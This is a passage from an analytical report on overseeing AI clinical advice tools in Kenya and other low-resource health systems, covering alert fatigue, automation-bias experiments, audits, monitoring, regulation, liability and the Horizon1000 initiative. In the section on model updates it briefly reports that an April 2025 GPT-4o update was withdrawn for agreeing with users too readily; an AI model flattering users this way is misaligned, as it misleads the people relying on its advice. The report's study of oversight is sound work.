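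Some of the changes behind this were technical. When many officers used the tool at once, responses slowed and arrived too late to be useful, so engineers rewrote the code. Before the rollout, they had also fixed a fault that triggered a new check whenever an officer acknowledged an alert. The check ran on half-written notes and often produced another alert. Staff also rewrote the instructions so that the software no longer recommended tests that Penda didn't offer.

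Other changes concerned how people worked. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so coaches taught them to write during the visit. Many officers were also surprised to learn how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues.

Several of these changes happened at about the same time, so nobody can tell which ones worked. They also didn't work for every officer. For an officer at the 10th percentile, who left fewer alerts unresolved than about nine in ten colleagues, the share of visits with unresolved alerts fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, it rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers had disengaged.

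Ranking people by a number can encourage them to improve the number instead of the care. An officer could clear a red alert by adding a phrase to the notes, but that would not explain the fall in inappropriate medicines. Ratings by doctors who didn't know about the tool also provide a check on the colours. The table shows how often these doctors found an error, grouped by the software's final colour for that part of the visit.

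| Final colour | Errors in tests | Errors in diagnosis | Errors in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about diagnosis and treatment but not about tests. Even among treatment plans that received a green tick, a third contained an error. An officer who takes the tick as approval may miss an error they would have found by checking their own work.

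Too many warnings cause a different problem, alert fatigue, in which staff ignore alerts because there are so many or because so many are wrong. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert, which would mean 13 or 14 visits a day for an officer who sees 30 patients. A red alert looks the same whether the patient is in danger or a vital sign is missing. In a survey, officers complained of alert fatigue and of advice that kept changing during a visit. Officers rated only one response in eight, and gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of those in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks.

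### Two deaths

Penda staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One of the patients who died was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. AI Consult, running silently, produced several red alerts that called for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the officer did not have access to the tool and could not see them.

The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose officer did have the tool. AI Consult recommended giving oxygen and checking the baby's breathing again. It is unclear whether the officer saw this advice, because this happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen and Penda did not yet record whether officers had acknowledged them.

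Korom and colleagues think both deaths might have been prevented if officers had seen and followed the alerts. They report that the software's advice did not actively cause harm in any of the 12 cases. Both conclusions are plausible, but the reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes a warning look clearer than it was at the time. Red alerts appeared in nearly half of visits, so many patients who recovered had them too. Safety reports also include only the harm that somebody notices and reports.

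The infant's death shows that a display fault can defeat human oversight before anyone has a chance to use their judgement. The young adult's death suggests that when a silent trial runs software on live patients, someone should probably watch for the few alerts that point to immediate danger.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Clinic records rarely show whether a clinician would have made the same mistake without the software. Researchers can test this in experiments because they decide when the advice is wrong. One of the most relevant experiments, in Pakistan, was limited to physicians who had already received at least 10 hours of training in using LLMs, including hands-on practice, according to the registry entry *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*.

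In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers randomly divided 44 physicians into two groups and gave them six written cases. All of the physicians could read ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and were free to ignore them. For one group, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases came with erroneous advice, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

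Training clearly didn't make these physicians immune. But the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the problem.

Experience helps clinicians somewhat in catching the software's mistakes, according to a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

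| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a manager couldn't tell from those cases alone which radiologists could catch an error. The experiment may exaggerate the danger in practice because the radiologists had no patient to examine and nobody's health was at stake. However, clinicians also accept wrong suggestions in real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the incorrect automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. About 10% of the patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

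Both experiments tested doctors. Clinical officers have less training and might be more easily misled, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often. But Penda's officers knew their patients and the local diseases, unlike a physician reading a written case.

### Losing skill

A clinician who relies on software for long enough may also lose the ability to check it. Agweyu and colleagues mention this risk and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. It covered four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible polyps. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found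 at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Only 19 doctors took part, all of them very experienced. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to highlight something and searched less carefully when it was off.

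Penda's experience suggests the opposite, since officers with AI Consult gradually wrote first drafts that triggered fewer red alerts. This may be because AI Consult comments after the officer has written something, so the officer still practises making the decision, whereas the colonoscopy software marks the polyp while the doctor is looking for it. But officers may instead have learned what to write in the notes to avoid alerts. Penda could test this by switching the tool off for some long-term users and comparing their decisions with those of colleagues who never had it. The answer matters most for clinics with unreliable power or internet, where staff regularly have to work without the software.

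### How well the remedies work

The strongest evidence from a setting with few doctors supports combining better-targeted alerts with coaching. Penda roughly halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, and the fall in clinical errors was larger once coaching began. Raising the alert threshold, as Penda did for gaps in patients' histories, reduces alerts but also hides some real errors. A simpler step would be to reserve pop-ups for immediate danger and use a quieter notice for incomplete notes.

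Asking clinicians to decide before they see the advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample and later received AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments with advice, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25%, correcting 29 errors and introducing 38. Time pressure didn't make the new errors more frequent but seemed to make them larger, which is worrying for busy clinics. *AI Consilium* describes the trial by Everett and colleagues, in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. At Penda, deciding first adds almost no work because officers write their notes anyway.

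Explanations of the software's advice are popular with designers but have a poor record of helping clinicians catch mistakes. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

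A more promising approach is for the software to withhold its advice when it is unsure, so that clinicians make up their own minds. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this limits the damage from wrong advice but increases false negatives, meaning clinicians miss more illness. They may take the lack of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong. Accepting more missed illness would be a bad trade-off in a clinic where the main danger is sending a sick child home.

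*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) is a planned trial of a milder approach with physicians who use ChatGPT-5.1. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the physicians will see information about the model's usual accuracy along with a prompt specific to each case. No results seem to be available yet.

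None of the Kenyan studies tested a second reader for high-risk cases, but a calculation from the audit's figures suggests that one could help. In the audit, 58% of harmful recommendations (67 of 115) got past one officer. If a second clinician independently let through the same share, about 34% (39 of 115) would get past both. The second clinician should judge the notes before seeing the software's advice, because otherwise the advice may lead both clinicians to make the same mistake.

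Reviewing every patient this way would need far too many staff. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so reviewing the riskiest 3% at ten minutes each would take about five hours of a clinician's time a day. Red alerts are too common to identify those patients, but a short list of danger signs could. Penda's call centre already phones some of the sicker patients the next day, but for an infant with low oxygen, the second clinician would have to look at the notes before the family leaves the clinic.

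## Which checks beyond the individual clinician can catch errors?

Officers in the Kenyan audit stopped fewer than half of the software's harmful recommendations, so a health service needs other people to catch the errors that clinicians miss. They can check for errors before launch, during rollout and for as long as the system runs.

| Check | What it can catch | Staff it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Missing data, slow responses, poor accuracy in local patients | An engineer, and clinicians to establish the right answers |
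| Local threshold setting | Too many alerts or too few | A data analyst and a senior clinician |
| Staged rollout | Problems that appear only when staff use the system | People to watch and coach in clinics |
| Sampled audit | Bad advice that nobody noticed | Experienced clinicians from outside the clinic |
| Incident reporting | Serious harm that somebody noticed | An investigator |
| Monitoring | Changes in patients, equipment or the model | A data analyst |
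| Power to suspend | Nothing new, but it limits harm from a known fault | A named senior clinician and a deputy |

### Before and during the launch

In a silent trial, as in the first phase of the Ugandan fever pilot, clinicians can't see the software's output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on pathology software, cites a review that found 75 such evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries.

*The silent trial* describes a Canadian model for detecting obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, in a silent trial, in which clinicians did not see its predictions. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets.

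According to *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), silent running can also measure delays, missing data and accuracy at each stage of care. A clinic with poor internet may learn more from the delays than from the accuracy figures.

Measuring accuracy requires many patients. A clinic needs around 100 critically ill patients to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about six percentage points. If 2% of its patients are critically ill, it has to follow 5,000 patients, which takes 71 days at 70 patients a day. Several clinics could share the work if their patients and equipment are similar.

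A service can also use silent data to set its alert threshold. In 2021, WHO and the research programme TDR published a toolkit that helps countries run a local study and choose a threshold for tuberculosis software. The study has to include sputum tests for some people with low scores. Live testing can also reveal faults in the display. Korom and colleagues report that an early version of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problem, so officers waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the green tick to tell them they could move on.

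A staged rollout limits how many patients a new fault can affect. During Penda's rollout, staff watched officers at work in every clinic and so discovered the slow responses that testing had missed.

A staged rollout works as a check only if somebody can stop the next stage. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* proposes five tests and says that failing any one should slow expansion. The tool should help at the clinician's hardest moment, cover patients with incomplete records, have evidence from ordinary clinics, produce decisions people can review and correct, and protect staff. The tests are sensible but include no numerical limits, so a ministry would have to set its own before the results come in.

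### How many records should an audit cover?

If the true rate of harmful advice is p, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no harmful advice is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p reaches about 3/n.

| Records reviewed, none harmful | Highest plausible rate | Reviewing time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 17 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

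Penda has 400,000 visits a year, so a 1% rate would mean 4,000 harmful recommendations a year and a 0.1% rate would mean 400. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful case. If they recognise only half, 300 clean records rule out only rates above 2%, instead of rates above 1%.

Penda's experience shows why the choice of reviewers matters. When it introduced the first version of AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 random consultations. One had too little documentation to judge, and the team rated none of the other 99 responses as unsafe. But the Kenyan doctors who later audited the same version found harmful advice in 7.8% of consultations. At that rate, a random sample of 99 would have about a one in 3,000 chance of containing no harmful advice.

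Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference between the audits. Penda may have changed the tool's instructions between them, or its team may have been more lenient than the doctors. The results are easier to reconcile if we count only major harm. The doctors found major harm in about 2.5% of consultations, and at that rate a sample of 99 consultations would include no cases of major harm about 8% of the time.

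Reviewers need to check more than whether advice follows guidelines. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that the advice in the larger audit agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, so an audit of agreement alone would have passed the tool. Nearly half of the harmful recommendations concerned medicines, so a service with little reviewing time could read extra records that contain prescriptions. It should still choose some records at random, because otherwise it will find only the kinds of error it already expects.

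### Who can do the reviewing?

A clinic with no doctor can send its records to a doctor elsewhere for review. Rwanda already has some of the infrastructure for this. More than 54,000 community health workers keep electronic records on smartphones, and a "virtual hospital" connects district hospitals to specialists around the clock, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda: How Digital Health Is Helping Reduce Maternal Deaths*. The specialists guide doctors through live emergencies, so the health ministry would have to pay for separate time to review records.

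Remote review is most valuable where nobody on site can judge the output. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, a large funder of tuberculosis programmes, describes mobile clinics that screen Sudanese refugees in Chad with X-ray software because there are no radiologists (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). A radiologist in another country could read a random sample of those X-rays a week later. That would be too late for some patients, but it could reveal that the software's threshold for flagging an X-ray was badly chosen.

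Countries that use the same software could also share a panel of reviewers. If 1,000 clinics each send three records, the panel has the 3,000 it needs to rule out an average harmful-advice rate of 0.1%. But three records provide very little information about any one clinic. If a faulty oximeter leads to harmful advice for 10% of patients at one clinic, there is only a 27% chance that its three records include such a patient. The panel would also need reviewers who know each country's drugs and guidelines.

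An LLM could do some of the first reading. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the same records as their doctors. For history-taking, GPT-4.1 and a doctor scored within one point of each other 87% of the time, compared with 78% for two doctors. But the estimated reduction in treatment errors from AI Consult was 22% using GPT-4.1's scores and 13% using the doctors'. GPT-4.1 may give overly high scores to notes shaped by GPT-4o, a model from the same company, and may miss some of the same errors. Doctors would still have to read a random sample of the records the LLM judged acceptable.

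### While the system is running

Incident reports reveal only a small share of errors. Penda's staff filed 12 reports during the 2025 study, although doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled. Reports are still worth collecting because they mostly concern serious harm, which a small random audit will usually miss. India has had a national reporting programme for medical devices since 2015. Such programmes suit software less well, because a nurse can see that a pump has broken but may never learn that a risk score was wrong.

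Monitoring means checking the figures a system already produces for change, or drift. Penda's managers can see the inputs and outputs of more than 8,000 model calls a day, but they mainly follow one number, the share of visits that end with an unresolved red alert. If that share is normally 20% and a clinic has 300 visits a week, chance alone will usually keep it between about 15% and 25%. A week at 30% is therefore a good reason to phone the clinic. The cause might be a new officer, a broken thermometer or a change in the model.

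Little published evidence shows how well such monitoring works. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found only 18 relevant studies, few of which monitored a system in live use. The live evidence came mostly from rich countries and from radiology. The researchers also found that monitoring was more useful when it was tied to a way of correcting the problems it detected.

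Updates need a separate test, because a supplier can change a model without being asked. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within days because it had made the model agree with users too readily. A clinic can use a fixed, dated version and keep a few hundred local cases with agreed answers. Before switching to a new version, staff run both versions on these cases, and a clinician reads every case where the answers differ. This review matters because a new version that corrects 30 answers but gets 10 wrong that the old one got right is better on average, yet one of those 10 could be a missed emergency.

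Checking is harder with software that keeps learning after launch, because an audit may be a poor guide to what the system does three months later. Gavi's *How adaptive AI is helping stretched health systems do more with less*, written from the viewpoint of a developer, Causal Foundry, describes a system that sends reminders to health facilities in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana and learns which ones work. Unpublished data from 394 users show 58% more interactions with the app, but more interactions do not necessarily mean better care. One remedy is to keep a randomly chosen group on a fixed version, so that staff can see whether the learning has helped or hurt.

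All of these checks depend on somebody with the authority to act. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert that was giving false warnings because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients (Finlayson et al., *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). No similar account from a low-income country seems to have been published, although services there may have suspended tools without reporting it.

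The power to suspend a system is easier to use if the limit is agreed in advance. If a ministry tolerates harmful advice in 1% of cases, a system at that limit should produce about three such cases in a sample of 300 records. A rule to suspend the system at eight or more would suspend one with a true rate of 1% about 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 4% about 91% of the time. The person in charge also needs a deputy who can act when they are off duty, such as at weekends.

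### Checking outbreak warnings

An epidemiologist who receives an outbreak alarm can first check whether cases have risen or only the reporting has changed. A new clinic, a late batch of forms or a different test can make reported cases jump. If no such change explains the increase, somebody has to visit the area.

Field visits can identify the cause of a suspected outbreak, as they did in Panzi, a remote part of the Democratic Republic of Congo about two days by road from Kinshasa. WHO's Disease Outbreak News reported 406 cases and 31 deaths from a mystery illness there between late October and early December 2024. News stories speculated about a new disease, and scanning software would have been right to flag them. Field teams examined patients, took samples and found mainly malaria and common respiratory infections, made deadlier by malnutrition. The alarm was still useful because people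 were dying of treatable diseases, but they needed malaria drugs and food instead of an Ebola-style response.

Agreeing on triggers in advance saves officials from debating every alarm from scratch. Under WHO's thresholds for meningitis in Africa, a district investigates at three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week (the alert threshold) and begins a mass response at ten (the epidemic threshold). These thresholds apply to areas with at least 30,000 people, because a single case makes the rate jump in smaller places. Cases go uncounted when clinics stop reporting, so an epidemiologist should be able to start an investigation before the trigger is reached.

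The most detailed evidence on whether the epidemiologist should also be allowed to change the forecast comes from business. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, probably because managers made them for a good reason, while small ones often reduced it. Managers were too optimistic when they raised a forecast.

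For epidemics, most studies compare people with models instead of testing adjustments. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse and colleagues, 2022) found that a group of human forecasters did about 11% better than an ensemble of models at predicting cases two weeks ahead, but 26% worse at predicting deaths. During an Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo, experts as a group did about as well as two models at predicting which areas would have cases the following month, but the models were better at ranking areas by risk (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2024, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real-time*).

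This favours leaving a forecast alone unless the reviewer has specific information that the model lacks. In Vietnam in 2022, the spread of a different dengue virus type would have justified a change, because D-MOSS had no data on it. The reviewer should save the original forecast with the changed one and the reason for the change, so that the ministry can later score both forecasts.

### The rules in force

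In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which accept inputs such as text and images. It recommends that governments require independent audits after release for models used on a large scale, with results published for different groups of users. The guidance is not binding, and a ministry that follows it has to find the auditors.

None of the four countries below seems to have a general AI law in force. They rely on device regulation and data protection law.

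| Country | Regulator of medical software | Data law on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Pharmacy and Poisons Board | 2019 act restricts decisions made solely by machine |
| Rwanda | Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority | 2021 law has a similar restriction |
| South Africa | South African Health Products Regulatory Authority | 2013 act has a similar restriction |
| India | Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation | 2023 act has no general restriction |

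Kenya's and Nigeria's regulators have recently issued guidelines on AI as a medical device, according to Global Voices' *Researchers in Africa are using AI* (2026). South Africa's regulator published requirements for AI-enabled devices in 2025. Kenya also has a Digital Health Act from 2023, and its Digital Health Agency was among the bodies that approved Penda's first study, though approval for a study is not a licence to sell a device. India has regulated medical software as a device since 2020, in four risk classes. Its telemedicine guidelines from the same year bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing, but allow doctors to use AI for support.

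The word "solely" in the African data laws leaves a large gap. A service that sends a woman a reply with no human involved may be covered if the reply significantly affects her. AI Consult probably isn't covered, because an officer makes the final decision, even if the officer accepts every suggestion without reading it.

The European Union's AI Act classes emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the training and authority to do this. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according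 to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The act doesn't protect patients in Nairobi or Kigali. But if a supplier sells the same product in Europe, an African ministry could ask for the safety documents the supplier will have to prepare there.

### Who is liable?

No court in these four countries seems to have published a judgment on clinical advice from AI, so liability has to be inferred from ordinary negligence law. In Kenya, South Africa and India, courts broadly ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. An officer who follows the software and prescribes a drug that is well known to be dangerous in pregnancy would probably still be liable. An officer who rejects good advice is not automatically negligent, but should record why, because a log with a red alert and no reason for dismissing it could help the patient's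 lawyer.

When AI advises standard care, a clinician may face more legal risk for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. In an American experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*) asked 2,000 adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Participants judged doctors who had accepted AI advice to give standard care less harshly than those who had rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no similar protection. African and Indian judges may decide differently, but a clinician who fears being blamed for dismissing an alert has a reason to accept it.

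The clinic, as the employer, is usually liable for its staff's negligence, and may be at fault itself if it ignored audit results or gave officers no time to check. Claims against suppliers are harder. South Africa's consumer law lets people claim for harm from defective goods, including software, without proving negligence. But AI Consult combines OpenAI's model, Penda's instructions and another company's record system, and a patient would struggle to show which was defective. WHO has suggested that governments consider funds that compensate patients without proof of fault. Unless suppliers and clinics paid into such a fund according to their record, they would have less reason to prevent errors.

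### Horizon1000

Horizon1000 is the largest test of whether oversight can keep up with deployment. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced the US$50 million plan in January 2026. It aims to bring AI tools for tasks including triage and referral to 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. OpenAI supplies the technology, and the foundation works with governments to oversee its introduction, according to Zawya (2026). Rwanda comes first, followed by Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

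The initiative's progress is hard to judge from outside. allAfrica's *Rwanda: What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) in July and Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026) in October both described it as starting with a pilot in Rwanda. Neither gives the number of clinics reached, and no results seem to be public.

Supporters argue that the need is too great to wait. Cullinan reports that Bill Gates hopes AI will make care much better and perhaps twice as efficient by cutting paperwork. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, wants decision support for the country's community health workers, who see malaria in about 70% of their cases. Sands expects poorer countries to adopt AI faster than rich ones, partly because they regulate less and partly because the software does work that nobody is there to do. The shortage of staff is a good reason to adopt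 AI faster, but lighter regulation is a concern because some of the delay in rich countries comes from checking the software.

Critics doubt the tools will last. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, cites unreliable power and internet, maintenance costs, and earlier technology projects that struggled after their initial funding ran out. Sands also warns that many clinics lack internet and some lack electricity. Observer notes that such partnerships give a few companies early influence over which tools and standards are adopted.

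The foundation's leaders concede part of this. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI cannot make up for cuts in health aid (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). allAfrica reports that its Africa director, Paulin Basinga, said in November that AI is not always needed and cannot replace basic services. Vyonne Njeri, the Penda officer who found the infant's heart defect, said at the foundation's meeting in Dakar that AI must never take over clinical judgement (Ezeobi, 2026, *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges*).

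The audit figures are a rough estimate of what oversight would take. They assume ten minutes per record and 1,700 working hours a year for each doctor.

| Yearly audit of 1,000 clinics | Records | Full-time doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 records in total | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| 300 records from each clinic | 300,000 | 29 |
| 3,000 records from each clinic | 3,000,000 | 294 |

The first design, which checks for faults in the shared software, costs the same for ten clinics as for 1,000, so it remains feasible as clinics are added. It would have to be repeated for each country's version and each major update. Checking every clinic takes more doctors as the number of clinics grows, but 29 doctors across four countries is feasible. At US$5.43 a record, the fee that Rutunda and colleagues paid general practitioners per answer, this would cost about US$1.6 million a year, or 3% of the Horizon1000 budget.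 Ruling out a rate of 0.1% at every clinic would take nearly 300 doctors, who would do more good by seeing patients.

Lack of independence is therefore a bigger obstacle than lack of money. According to Xtalks, the partners say they will judge progress by whether the tools improve patient care and health professionals' daily work. But one partner supplies the technology, the other oversees its introduction, and both have an interest in reaching 1,000 clinics on time. They do not seem to have published an audit plan, an error limit or the name of anyone who can suspend the tools. Rwanda's health ministry could ask for all three during the pilot. It could also require reviewers whom the partners did not choose to audit each group of clinics before the next group starts.
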